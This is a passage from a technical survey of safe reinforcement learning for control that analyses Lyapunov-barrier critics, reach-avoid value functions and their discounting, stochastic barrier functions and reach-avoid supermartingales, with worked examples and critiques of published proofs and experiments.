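LBAC alternates between flying an episode of up to N steps with the actor and updating the actor and critic networks. It stores the transitions from each episode in a buffer. To update the networks, it draws batches of 512 stored transitions and relabels those that start in the goal or the unsafe set. Each network has two hidden layers of 256 units. The actor outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution, from which the controller draws its action. The critic Q(s, a) estimates the cost of taking action a in state s and following the actor afterwards, so V(s) is the value of Q at the actor's action in s.

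The critic's loss is the average over a batch of

½(Q(s, a) − target)² + λ(U′ − U + α₄ĉ).

The critic's target is the recorded cost plus γ times the value of the next state, as estimated by a slowly updated copy of the critic. U′ and U are the critic's values for the next and current states, set to 0 outside the undecided region. The Lagrange multiplier λ rises while the estimated decrease condition is violated, falls when it is satisfied, and can't go below zero. The actor's loss is the critic's value for the actor's action, plus a term that keeps the actions random enough for exploration. The algorithm stops when the decrease condition holds.

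The loss has α₄ĉ where the theorem has α₄c(s). Since c(s) never exceeds ĉ, the loss's condition is stricter for the same α₄. The quadrotor's cost is at most 4.21 and ĉ is 2000, so the required fall is at least 475 times the theorem's. If no flight crashes and the critic is exact, the average fall per undecided step can't exceed the largest cost, so the stricter condition can hold only if α₄ is at most about 0.002. With a larger α₄, the multiplier would keep growing as long as the controller flew safely. Crashes would make the condition easier to satisfy, since each one adds a fall of up to 2000, or far more if C recurs. Du and colleagues' table of settings doesn't include α₄.

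The position of the multiplier matters more. In Han and colleagues' 2020 algorithm, the decrease condition constrains the policy, so a violation changes the actions. Du and colleagues put the condition in the critic's loss, so a violation changes the critic's estimate. Over complete episodes flown by the current policy, the values in U′ − U cancel, as in the proof, except for the starting value, which has a minus sign. Minimizing the loss therefore raises the critic's estimate at starting states, which helps satisfy the inequality without improving any action.

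This distortion is conservative, because it moves good starts towards the threshold. But the critic then no longer estimates the value function, so the terminal-cost lemma doesn't apply to it exactly. The actor still responds indirectly, since it minimizes the same critic. The actor's update is also unclear, because the paper's objective evaluates the critic in the present state, while the printed gradient evaluates it in the next one.

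The stopping rule is also weaker than the theorem's condition. The theorem averages over episodes run by the final controller, but the buffer also holds transitions from earlier controllers, including those from a 500-episode warm start with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm. An inequality that holds for this mixture may fail for the final controller. A finite sample can satisfy the inequality by chance, and Du and colleagues don't give a confidence level.

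Kushwaha and Biron describe LBAC's critic as satisfying the constraints at each step, but the method only constrains an average over a batch, which can be low enough while V rises in many of the states. Their wider assessment is more accurate. They list brittle tuning of the multiplier as a weakness of Lyapunov-barrier critics in general, and they identify an open problem in determining when certificates learned from samples remain valid despite approximation error and a change in the distribution of states.

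### Simulated and real flights

Du and colleagues compared LBAC with three other model-free methods. *Risk Sensitive Policy Optimization* and *Safety Q-Functions for RL* both add a safety critic. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* adds a weighted penalty for violations to the objective. LBAC and the two methods with safety critics converged within 2,300 episodes, but the penalty method hadn't converged after 3,000. LBAC had the fewest violations during training. These results come from five random seeds per method on one task.

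The settings may account for part of the difference. The two methods with a safety critic used a risk threshold of 0.2, which permitted actions with a discounted violation probability of up to 20%, while LBAC has no such allowance. A lower threshold might have reduced their violations, though it might also have slowed learning. The comparison also doesn't include LBAC without the multiplier, which would be an ordinary actor-critic method with relabeled data and a large crash penalty, so it's unclear whether the decrease condition contributed to the result.

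Du and colleagues plotted the critic's values over the flight space for a quadrotor at rest, after 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 training episodes. The contour where the value is 2000 moved closer to the edges of the obstacles as training went on, but the critic misclassified a corner of the left obstacle.

They also flew the learned controllers in simulation from uniformly sampled positions. Flights from the safe region reached the goal, and flights from the unsafe region ended in violations. The critic's value fell on average along ten of the trajectories. They plotted V rather than U, and V should rise on the way into an obstacle, so this fall is better evidence of progress than the theorem's own condition.

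These tests provide little evidence about irrecoverable states, which are the hard part of the classification. A quadrotor that starts inside an obstacle violates the constraint at once, and one that starts at rest outside the obstacles can usually avoid them. The plots therefore mostly compare the critic with a map of the obstacles. The harder cases are those where the quadrotor starts out flying fast towards a wall. Du and colleagues sampled only positions because, they say, it's difficult to start a robot in a chosen position with a chosen velocity. At 0.25 metres per second, there may be few irrecoverable flights anyway.

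For the hardware test, Du and colleagues transferred the controllers directly from the simulator to a Crazyflie and measured its state with a motion capture system. They show flights from initial heights of 0.35 and 1.2 metres. The lower height is harder for a quadrotor to the right of the wall, which must climb 0.65 metres before it can cross. They state that LBAC's controllers did better than the other methods' at both reaching the goal and staying safe, but they support this with plotted trajectories, not success rates.

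They had also tried training separate Lyapunov and barrier critics, but these didn't converge. Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, got separate certificates to work on two simulated tasks, with fewer violations than their baselines. But they also gave the algorithm an approximate model of the system, a learned correction to that model, and a backup controller. The backup controller takes over when no action satisfies both certificates, and it prioritizes safety.

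Zhao and colleagues take their stability condition from Han and colleagues' 2020 theorem but enforce it differently. They require the Lyapunov function to fall by a fixed fraction from *every* sampled state to the next state predicted by the model, so a few successful flights can't compensate for others that hover. They don't check the condition between samples, and it depends on the model's accuracy. Their formal goal is for the expected cost to converge to zero, without a deadline.

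### The 2026 successor

A finite-time theorem needs a finite set of data, which later work from the same group aimed to supply. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier results, including their own from 2020, for relying on infinite data. Their new theorem uses M recorded trajectories of T steps each. It has no unsafe set and again establishes convergence, now with a stated confidence.

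Their Lyapunov function L is at most α₂c(s), where the cost c(s) is the squared distance to the target, capped at c̄. The theorem requires the recorded average of

L(next state) − L(state) + α₃c(state)

to be at most −ε, for some ε > 0. The trajectories must also be long enough:

T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−κ)), with b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄.

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how slowly the distribution of states settles down. The system is then stable with a confidence of at least

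1 − exp(−2M((ε − 2b₁T^(κ−1))/b₂)²), with b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄.

The proof bounds the difference between taking T steps and infinitely many, and it uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error from M independent trajectories.

No data can satisfy both requirements. Along one trajectory, the changes in L add up to its final value minus its starting value, so L falls by at most its starting value, which is at most α₂c̄. The average fall per step is therefore at most α₂c̄/T, which reaches ε only if T ≤ α₂c̄/ε. But b₁ is larger than α₂c̄ and the exponent 1/(1 − κ) is greater than 1, so the second requirement makes T larger than α₂c̄/ε. The requirements conflict because the average fall shrinks in proportion to 1/T, while the allowance for states that haven't settled yet shrinks more slowly.

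The two requirements conflict under the published settings. With c̄ = 1000, α₃ = 0.005, ε = 0.0001 and α₂ = 0.01 (the smallest value that the form of L allows), T must be at most 100,000 steps to meet the first requirement and more than 150,000 to meet the second. A larger α₂ raises both limits, but the lower limit on T always stays above the upper limit. The training trajectories had 250 steps.

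Even without this conflict, the stated confidence would require testing the final policy and L on new trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality applies if L and the policy are fixed before the trajectories are recorded, but the algorithm adjusts both and keeps collecting batches until one passes the test. After enough attempts, a batch may pass by luck.

Han and colleagues tested their algorithm, L-REINFORCE, on one simulated task, balancing a pole on a cart and bringing the cart to the centre of its track. L-REINFORCE steadied both the cart and the pole from several starting positions, while the classic algorithm REINFORCE left the cart away from the centre and the pole swinging. They also show that REINFORCE is a special case of their method, in which the cost serves as the Lyapunov function and α₃ is 1.

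## Value functions whose sign marks the reach-avoid set

With a sum of costs, the threshold between success and failure depends on the terminal cost C, the discount factor and the horizon. Hsu and colleagues instead score each trajectory by its best and worst moments. The score is zero or negative exactly when the agent completes the reach-avoid task, so the threshold is always zero. Control theorists already compute such functions on grids using *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis*, but grid size limits this method to about five state variables. Hsu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to handle more.

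### Margins and the payoff

An engineer first describes the goal and the unsafe set with *margins*, which are usually signed distances. The target margin l(s) is zero or negative in the goal and positive elsewhere. The safety margin g(s) is positive in the unsafe set and zero or negative elsewhere.

Suppose the agent visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its payoff is

min over τ of max{ l(s_τ), g(s₀), g(s₁), …, g(s_τ) }.

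The maximum is zero or negative only if the agent is in the goal at step τ and has entered no unsafe state up to then. If the agent enters an unsafe state before reaching the goal, the positive g stays in the maximum for every later τ. If it does so afterward, the maximum at the arrival step is unchanged. The payoff therefore reflects the order of events, even if neither set is absorbing. V(s) is the lowest payoff any policy can achieve from s or, if the policy is fixed, that policy's payoff.

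In the corridor, let l(k) = k − 0.5 be the signed distance to the edge of the goal cell and g(k) = k − 9.5 the signed distance to the edge of the pit. When the agent starts from cell 5, l is lowest on arrival at the goal, where it is −0.5. The largest g on the way is −4.5, so V(5) = −0.5, and every cell from 0 to 7 has the same value. From cell 8 the agent never gets closer to the goal than its starting point, so V(8) = 7.5. Cells 9 and 10 have values of 8.5 and 9.5.

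Hsu and colleagues point out that the reach-avoid set can differ from the overlap between the states from which the agent can reach the goal and those from which it can stay safe. From some states, the agent may be able to do either but not both. From others, it may be able to reach the goal safely even though a later crash is inevitable.

### Working back from a deadline

With no steps left, the payoff is V₀(s) = max{l(s), g(s)}. With N steps left, it is

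V_N(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over actions of V_{N−1}(s′) } },

where s′ is the next state. The agent can either count the present state as its arrival or go on, whichever gives the lower score, but the present safety margin applies in both cases. V_N(s) is zero or negative exactly when the agent can arrive safely within N steps. This gives a finite-time guarantee without a discount factor or a terminal cost, and without assuming that every state succeeds or fails in time. In cell 5 of the corridor, V_N falls from 4.5 at N = 0 to 0.5 at N = 4, and becomes −0.5 at N = 5.

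The drawback is that the value depends on the time left as well as the state. A table needs a separate entry for each N, a neural network needs the time as an extra input, and the best action in a state may change as the deadline approaches. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022) add in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to know in advance how long a complex or uncertain system will need. If the horizon is too short, starting states from which the system could safely reach the target with more time count as failures.

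Both groups therefore let N go to infinity. The recursion becomes the *reach-avoid Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over actions of V(s′) } }.

The sign of V now shows whether the agent can arrive at all, but not when.

Removing the horizon also allows false solutions. Under the corridor policy that moves back and forth between cells 4 and 5, the agent's closest approach to the goal is cell 4, so the true value of both cells is 3.5. But a value of −4 in both cells also satisfies the equation, since max{−5.5, min{3.5, −4}} = −4 in cell 4 and max{−4.5, min{4.5, −4}} = −4 in cell 5. Cells 6 and 7 then get values of −3.5 and −2.5. This solution marks four cells as successes, although the agent never reaches the goal from any of them. An algorithm that starts from V₀ and adds one step at a time finds the true solution, but training that starts from arbitrary network weights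 might converge to a false one.

Even the true solution can guide an agent poorly, because all the successful cells have a value of −0.5. An agent that chooses its actions by value therefore has no basis for preferring a step towards the goal over a step away from it.

### What discounting repairs and what it costs

An update rule is a *contraction* if it always multiplies the largest difference between two functions by at most a fixed factor below 1. It then has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. The undiscounted update never increases the largest difference, because taking the maximum or minimum with the same number can't increase the gap between two values. But it can leave the difference unchanged, as it does for the true and false solutions above, which stay 7.5 apart after any number of updates.

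Hsu and colleagues obtain a contraction by mixing in the score for stopping at once:

V_γ(s) = (1 − γ) max{l(s), g(s)} + γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over actions of V_γ(s′) } }.

Discounting acts as if the episode ended at each step with probability 1 − γ. The next state's value enters only through the term multiplied by γ, so each update shrinks differences between candidate value functions by that factor. (The paper's theorem on Q-learning has a maximum over the next action where this equation requires a minimum.) With γ = 0.9, the equation for the back-and-forth policy now has a unique solution, 3.5 in cell 4 and 3.6 in cell 5.

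However, the score for stopping at once is positive everywhere outside the goal, so discounting raises the values of successful states too. Under the original corridor policy,

V_γ(k) = k − 0.5 − (γ + γ² + … + γᵏ) for cells 0 to 7.

With γ = 0.9, this gives −0.4 in cell 1, −0.21 in cell 2 and 0.061 in cell 3, so cells 3 to 7 wrongly count as failures. The error shrinks as γ approaches 1:

| γ | Cells with V_γ ≤ 0 |
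|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0–1 |
| 0.9 | 0–2 |
| 0.95 | 0–4 |
| 0.98 | 0–6 |
| 0.99 | 0–7 |

Hsu and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The discounted set never includes a state outside the true reach-avoid set, and it grows with γ. It approaches the true set as γ approaches 1, provided the true set has a nonempty interior and V isn't constant around any point where it is zero.

The corridor shows why the condition on V is needed. If l(k) = k, the margin is zero in the goal and V is zero in all of cells 0 to 7. For every γ below 1, V_γ is then positive everywhere except in the goal. A more negative margin in the goal makes the set easier to recover. If l is −5 in the goal cell and otherwise unchanged, γ = 0.9 is enough to recover all of cells 0 to 7. Discounting therefore makes the recovered set depend on the sizes of the margins as well as their signs.

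A γ close to 1 makes learning slow. Reducing the initial error to 1% takes 21 updates of every state with γ = 0.8, but about 46,000 with γ = 0.9999. Hsu and colleagues found that their network couldn't learn the value function well if γ started at 0.99. In some experiments they therefore start γ at 0.8 and halve its distance to 1 at regular intervals, up to 0.999999. The set of states marked as successes starts close to the goal and spreads outwards as γ rises.

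### Discounting that preserves the sign

Li and colleagues' 2022 method discounts the margins themselves, so γ changes the size of the value but not its sign. High values are good here. The margin r is positive only in the goal, and the margin c is positive only in safe states. The payoff is

max over t of min{ γᵗr(s_t), c(s₀), γc(s₁), …, γᵗc(s_t) },

and the Bellman equation is

V(s) = min{ c(s), max{ r(s), γ · max over actions of V(s′) } }.

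This update is a contraction, and for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, V is positive exactly in the reach-avoid set, so there is no need to raise γ during training.

With r = −l and c = −g, the successful corridor cells have V(k) = 0.5γᵏ. For γ = 0.9, the values in cells 8, 9 and 10 are −0.405, −0.45 and −0.5. If the agent moves back and forth between cells 4 and 5, it stays safe but never arrives, and the value of cells 4 to 7 is exactly zero.

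This value function also contains a deadline, even though its horizon is infinite. Let r_max be the largest value of r. If V(s) is positive, some arrival time t satisfies γᵗr_max ≥ V(s), so the agent can arrive safely within

ln(r_max/V(s)) / ln(1/γ)

steps. Raising the threshold from zero to r_max·γᴺ therefore certifies arrival within N steps. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.295, selects exactly cells 0 to 5.

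Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) show in *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* that a smaller γ favours policies that reach the goal sooner. They also prove that V is continuous if γL < 1, where L is an upper bound on the factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. A continuous function should be easier for a neural network to fit. In their example, x′ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), where the controller chooses u between −1 and 1 and an opponent chooses d between −0.5 and 0.5. The goal is x < −1, and x must stay above −2. The controller wins from any start below 0.5, because at 0.5 the drift to the right cancels its advantage over the opponent. The undiscounted value jumps at 0.5, but for γ below 0.99 the discounted value falls to zero without a jump.

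The value's smooth fall makes its sign hard to determine. From x = 0.4, the controller needs 273 steps to reach the goal against the worst disturbance. The value there is about 0.02 with γ = 0.99 but less than a millionth with γ = 0.95, which is far smaller than a trained network's error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that numerical errors can make the learned set too small when γ is low, and they chose γ = 0.95 for their robots.

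Their critic's training error fell faster with γ = 0.95 than with γ = 0.9999, which they suggest is due to continuity. But a lower γ also makes the update contract faster, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Staying safe after arrival

A reach-avoid guarantee covers the agent only until it reaches its goal. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee by using a *backup set* as the goal, a small safe region in which a known controller can keep the system forever. If the agent stays safe for T seconds and is in a backup set at time T, it can switch to that controller and remain safe indefinitely. A finite calculation thus proves safety without a time limit. A longer T usually enlarges the set of starting states from which this works.

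Rabiee and Safari train a neural policy to reach the backup sets from farther away. Before relying on the policy in a state, they simulate it for T seconds with a model of the system. A badly trained policy therefore reduces the number of states the robot may explore but doesn't make exploration unsafe. They check safety only at sampled times in the simulation, so they also require a margin that covers how far the system can move between samples.

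The experiments tested the method on a simulated pendulum with limited torque and two backup sets, one around the upright position and one around an angle of 90 degrees. The task reward was highest at about 46 degrees, which the two backup controllers didn't cover. After 100 training episodes, the neural policy had extended the safe region to include that angle. Training with backup sets led to no violations, compared with several when training without protection. Adding the neural policy also increased the reward. As printed, the controller for the 90-degree set applies no torque at the set's centre, where gravity's effect is greatest, so the formula presumably omits a constant term.

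In *Solving Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems Using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024) learn the backup set too. They first look for the largest part of the goal where the agent can stay despite disturbances. They then solve a reach-avoid problem with that part as the target, and switch controllers when the agent arrives. With exact value functions, this method finds every state from which the agent can reach the goal safely and stay there.

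In one of their tests, a simulated air taxi had to avoid a building and two other aircraft. From 1,000 starting states in the learned set, an ordinary reach-avoid policy reached the target safely in 98.9% of flights but never stayed, because it arrived too fast to stop. The two-stage policy arrived safely in 94.3% of flights and stayed in 93.0%. The difference was smaller when a drone followed a ground vehicle. The drone stayed in 94.1% of flights under the two-stage policy and 91.4% under the ordinary one. Chenevert and colleagues suggest that the ordinary policy had learned to fly more slowly in this test because the vehicle could dodge.

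On a cart that moves along a track, the method's set had a volume of 17.02, compared with 1.98 for a control Lyapunov barrier function. The difference shows how conservative that particular function was, but a better one might cover more.

The first stage's value function discounts the margins the same way as Li and colleagues', so its value is exactly zero wherever the agent can stay and negative elsewhere. This is a weakness, since no network outputs exactly zero across a whole region. The sign of the network's error therefore determines which states count as ones where the agent can stay. Li and colleagues' 2022 paper uses the same construction to learn where three simulated carts can stay safe. Of 1,000 starting states in the learned set, only 79.2% kept the carts safe for 600 steps.

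### How often the learned sign is wrong

Hsu and colleagues first compared their objective with a sum of costs on a particle that constantly moves upwards and can steer only sideways. The sum gave a reasonable reach-avoid set only with a suitable crash penalty. When two thin obstacles blocked the way, policies trained on the sum failed to avoid them when starting from the central region, while the reach-avoid policy succeeded from almost every starting point where success was possible. But the discount factor was 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for the reach-avoid objective. An event 100 steps ahead therefore keeps 0.6% of its weight under the sum and 99% under the reach-avoid objective, which may explain part of the difference.

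They then measured how often a state with a negative value still led to failure under the learned policy. This *false-success rate* was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simulated car with three state variables. It was 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars, each with six state variables. By the theorem, discounting never produces a false success, so all these errors come from training. For the single car, simulating the policy from the starting state removes the false successes if the simulator is accurate.

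Simulation is less reliable in a game, because the simulated opponent may play badly. In the pursuit game, an attacking car tries to reach a target before a defending car catches it, and both use learned policies. Hsu and colleagues took starts from which the attacker won in simulation and tried up to 59,049 alternative sequences of moves for the defender. For 33% of these starts, at least one sequence stopped the attacker from winning. The search held each move for several steps, so a more flexible defender might stop the attacker from more of them.

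In Li and colleagues' 2022 experiment, a cart tried to reach its target while keeping its distance from two other carts, with disturbances working against it. Every start in the learned set should have succeeded, but only 85.4% of 1,000 sampled starts did so within 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues then added a penalty λ to the training loss to lower the values. With exact training, the penalized value lies between V − λ/(1 − γ) and V − λ. The success rate rose to 88.4% with λ = 0.01 and 91.3% with λ = 0.05.

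The stronger penalty shrank the set by 17.5%, enough to remove all of the 14.6% of starts that had failed, but it removed roughly ten good starts for every seven bad ones. The controllers also differed and had trained for different lengths of time. The loss of good starts may be partly because the penalty excludes slow successes as well as doubtful ones. With γ = 0.99 and a largest target margin of 2, an exact function with λ = 0.05 rejects every start that needs more than 367 steps, or about 7 seconds.

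In the 2024 work, 88.9% of starts in the learned set succeeded in a drone race and 99.2% in a highway overtaking task. These runs used random disturbances, whereas a positive value is supposed to guarantee success against the worst possible disturbances. Li and colleagues don't treat the learned sign as a guarantee, and they certify part of the set separately.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply signed value functions to cars that swerve around obstacles on slippery roads. Their safety margin combines the distance to the obstacle with a limit on skidding, since a manoeuvre that avoids the obstacle may make the car spin. They combine the two using a smooth approximation of the maximum that is never lower than the true one, which makes the margin conservative. They use recordings of extreme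 driving to learn whether the car can stay safe over a future period. They report that their controller reached the goal more often than the baselines and kept larger safety margins, both in simulation and in a real vehicle.

However, the signed function covers only safety, and a separate reward encourages the car to reach the goal. Jiang and colleagues also turn the learned value into a cost in a constrained Markov decision process, which limits only the average cost.

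### What an approximate function can prove

If a learned function V̂ is within ε of Li and colleagues' exact V everywhere, then V̂(s) > ε proves that s is in the reach-avoid set. By the contraction property, if V̂ violates the Bellman equation by at most η in every state, its error is at most η/(1 − γ), which is 20η for γ = 0.95 and 10,000η for γ = 0.9999. The same bound holds for Hsu and colleagues' discounted equation, where raising γ towards 1 brings the set given by the exact solution closer to the true reach-avoid set but greatly weakens the error bound on the learned function. Training minimizes the average squared violation at sampled states, which doesn't limit the largest violation.

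Even a correct sign for V shows only that *some* policy succeeds. The learned controller may still fail, so a guarantee for it must use the state s′ to which that controller actually leads. Suppose that, wherever V̂ is positive,

V̂(s) ≤ min{ c(s), max{ r(s), γV̂(s′) } }.

Then every such state is safe, because c(s) is at least V̂(s). Until the agent reaches the goal, r(s) is zero or negative, so V̂ must grow by a factor of at least 1/γ per step. Since V̂ can't exceed its maximum V̂_max, the agent reaches the goal within ln(V̂_max/V̂(s))/ln(1/γ) steps.

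This argument doesn't require V̂ to be accurate. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a function equal to 0.5 × 0.8ᵏ in cell k, for k from 0 to 7, and negative elsewhere satisfies the inequality. It underestimates the true values, and its deadline from cell 7 is 14.8 steps instead of 7, but it is still enough to prove safe arrival. With γ = 1, the inequality would only require that the value not fall, and the agent that moves back and forth between cells 4 and 5 could satisfy it forever.

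If training averages the payoffs in a random system, the sign no longer shows whether a start will succeed. Suppose a start leads to a payoff of −5 half the time and to a crash with a payoff of 1 the other half. Its average is −2, which counts as a success under Hsu and colleagues' convention. Methods for random systems therefore need to learn the probability of success instead.

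## Certificates that bound the probability of success

Random disturbances usually rule out a guarantee of success on every run. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the next disturbance can carry the system out of the set from any state. If the chance of this is 0.1% per step, the system has an 18% chance of leaving within 200 steps and will almost certainly leave within 10,000. A better controller can't reduce the chance to zero, because the noise acts after the controller has chosen its action.

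A system may well reach its goal before it leaves the safe set, so the probability of success can be high even when the probability of staying safe forever is zero. A useful guarantee is therefore a lower bound p on the probability of success. Success can still be guaranteed with certainty in some systems whose disturbances have a known maximum size.

### A failed claim of almost-sure safety

A guarantee with probability 1 is more plausible in continuous time, where Gaussian noise moves the state without making it jump. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed to prove such a guarantee for two kinds of barrier function. A *zero* barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the controller must keep the average rate of change of h at or above −h. A *reciprocal* barrier function B becomes infinite at the edge, and the controller must limit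 the average growth rate of B.

Clark and Fan (2023), in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, refute the claim that these functions guarantee safety almost surely. Their counterexample is a particle in Brownian motion, which has noise but no drift. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and the barrier function is h = x. The barrier condition requires the average rate of change of h to be at least −h, and it holds throughout the safe set because that rate is 0 and h is never negative there. Yet a particle that starts at x = 1 has a 32% probability of reaching zero within one time unit, and it almost surely leaves the safe set eventually.

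The error is in an induction. The proof divides time at the moments when h crosses a level θ, which is no higher than the starting value of h, and establishes a lower bound for h on each interval between crossings. But these intervals may not cover all of time. Once Brownian motion crosses a level, it crosses it again infinitely often within any length of time, however short. All the later crossing times therefore coincide with the first, the intervals between them have length zero, and the induction never gets past the first crossing.

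The original proof for reciprocal barrier functions has the same gap, but So and colleagues prove the result another way. A short argument covers the case where B is nonnegative and its average growth rate is at most a constant b. If we stop the process when B reaches a high level n, the average of B at time t is at most B₀ + bt, where B₀ is its starting value. The probability that B has reached n by then is therefore at most (B₀ + bt)/n. This goes to zero as n grows, so B almost surely never becomes infinite.

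Such a controller needs unlimited force. If B = 1/h and the noise in h has strength σ, the upward drift of h near the edge must be at least about σ²/h. Even unlimited drift isn't sufficient unless it grows fast enough near the edge. Work by So and colleagues shows that with a drift of aσ²/h^q, for a constant a > 0 and noise that doesn't fade, the system may reach the edge if q < 1 but never does if q > 1. If q = 1, it stays safe when a is at least 1/2, so the condition for B = 1/h requires about twice the necessary drift.

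Real motors have limited force, and a digital controller acts only at intervals, so noise can push the state out of the safe set between actions. For such systems, a zero barrier function h can still give a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for a limited time. If h never exceeds M, the condition on its rate of change implies that the system stays safe until time T with probability at least h(x₀)e⁻ᵀ/M, where x₀ is the starting state. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, also propose a version of the zero barrier function that bounds the probability of staying safe.

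### Reach-avoid supermartingales

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use one to certify both safety and arrival in discrete time. For a required success probability p < 1, a *reach-avoid supermartingale* is a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions for some ε > 0:

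- V ≥ 0 in every state.
- V ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- V falls by at least ε on average at each step from any state outside the goal where V ≤ 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95, V must rise from at most 1 to at least 20 before the agent can enter the unsafe set. This is unlikely because V tends to fall.

For the proof, let L = 1/(1 − p), and let X equal V along a run until the agent reaches the goal or V reaches L or more. If the agent reaches the goal first, X is 0 from then on. If V reaches L or more first, X stays at L. V falls on average before either event, replacing it with 0 or L can only lower it, and X is constant afterwards. X is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 or below.

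Now stop each run when X reaches L, or at step n if it hasn't done so by then. The average of X over the stopped runs is still at most 1. The runs that reached L contribute L times their probability to this average, and the others contribute at least 0, so

L · P(X reaches L by step n) ≤ 1.

By the *maximal inequality* for nonnegative supermartingales, the probability that V ever reaches L is therefore at most 1/L = 1 − p. Every unsafe state has V ≥ L, so the agent enters the unsafe set before the goal with probability at most 1 − p. By the drift theorem, the agent almost surely enters one of these two sets eventually, so it reaches the goal safely with probability at least p.

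If there is an unsafe set, p must be less than 1, because 1/(1 − p) is undefined at p = 1. Without an unsafe set, V only has to be a ranking supermartingale, which proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1.

Suppose that in the corridor the agent moves left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 from cells 1 to 7, and that cells 8 and 9 still lead into the pit. Let V = 2ᵏ⁻³ in cell k. Each step from cells 1 to 7 then reduces V by 20% on average. The smallest average fall is in cell 1, from 0.25 to 0.2, which gives ε = 0.05. V is at most 1 in cells 0 to 3 and at least 32 in cells 8 to 10. V is therefore a valid certificate with p = 0.95 for starts in cells 0 to 3. The true probability of success from cell 3 is 99.9%.

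Žikelić and colleagues represent V as a neural network, train it together with the controller, and formally verify the conditions. They compared this with a simpler method that learns a ranking supermartingale without any safety condition, rescales it, and calculates p from its lowest value in the unsafe set. For a two-dimensional system, the joint method certified a success probability of 93.3% and the simpler method 83.4%. For an inverted pendulum, the figures were 92.1% and 47.9%. In a collision-avoidance task, the joint method certified 90.4%, while the simpler method failed. A function that proves the system reaches its target can have low values in unsafe states, so it may be a poor basis for a safety bound.

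*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) extends supermartingale certificates to systems with unknown parameters by including the parameters in the state.

### Adding a deadline

The theorem of Žikelić and colleagues has no deadline, but their conditions imply one. Call a run *decided* when the agent reaches the goal or V reaches 1/(1 − p). Until then, V falls by at least ε on average at each step, so by the drift theorem the expected time to a decision is at most V(x₀)/ε ≤ 1/ε. By Markov's inequality, the run is still undecided after T steps with probability at most 1/(εT). Subtracting this from p gives

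P(success within T steps) ≥ p − 1/(εT).

With p = 0.95, ε = 0.05 and T = 400, the probability of being undecided is at most 1/20, so the agent succeeds within 400 steps with probability at least 0.90.

This bound adds the largest possible risk of failure to the largest possible risk of lateness, but the two can't both occur. The average final value of V plus ε times the average number of steps can't exceed the starting value, which is at most 1. A failed run ends with V at L or above, and an undecided run has taken T steps, so

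L · P(failure) + εT · P(undecided) ≤ 1.

In the example, L and εT are both 20, so the two probabilities add up to at most 0.05, and the agent succeeds within 400 steps with probability at least 0.95. In general, the bound is the smaller of p and 1 − 1/(εT). With a deadline of at least 1/(ε(1 − p)) steps, the guaranteed probability is still p.

The deadline is much earlier when V falls proportionally. Cao and colleagues describe a later *multiplicative* version of the certificate, in which V falls on average by at least a fraction λ at each step and is at least δ > 0 outside the goal. After T steps, undecided runs contribute at most (1 − λ)ᵀ to the average of V, so the probability of being undecided is at most (1 − λ)ᵀ/δ. In the corridor, λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.25, so the probability of being undecided after 20 steps is at most 0.046, and the guaranteed success probability is 0.904.

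The choice of argument changes the deadline considerably, even though the system and V are the same:

| Argument | Steps that guarantee 90% success from cell 3 |
|---|---|
| Constant fall, risks added separately | 400 |
| Constant fall, risks combined | 200 |
| Proportional fall | 20 |
| Exact calculation | 9 |

### Certificates that change with time

The exact calculation works backwards from the deadline, like the finite-horizon recursion for signed value functions. Let Pₖ(s) be the probability of success from state s within k steps. It is 1 in the goal and 0 in the unsafe set. In every other state, P₀ is 0 and Pₖ(s) is the expected value of Pₖ₋₁ at the next state. In the corridor, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. With continuous states, Pₖ usually has no simple formula.

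Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, approximate Pₖ from below with a separate polynomial R(s, k) for each number of remaining steps k. Every R is nonnegative, and the following conditions limit how far it can exceed Pₖ, using nonnegative allowances αₖ and βₖ:

- R(s, k) ≤ 1 + αₖ in the goal.
- R(s, k) ≤ αₖ in the unsafe set.
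- R(s, 0) ≤ α₀ in undecided states.
- R(s, k) − αₖ ≤ E[R(s′, k − 1)] − αₖ₋₁ + βₖ in undecided states, for k ≥ 1.

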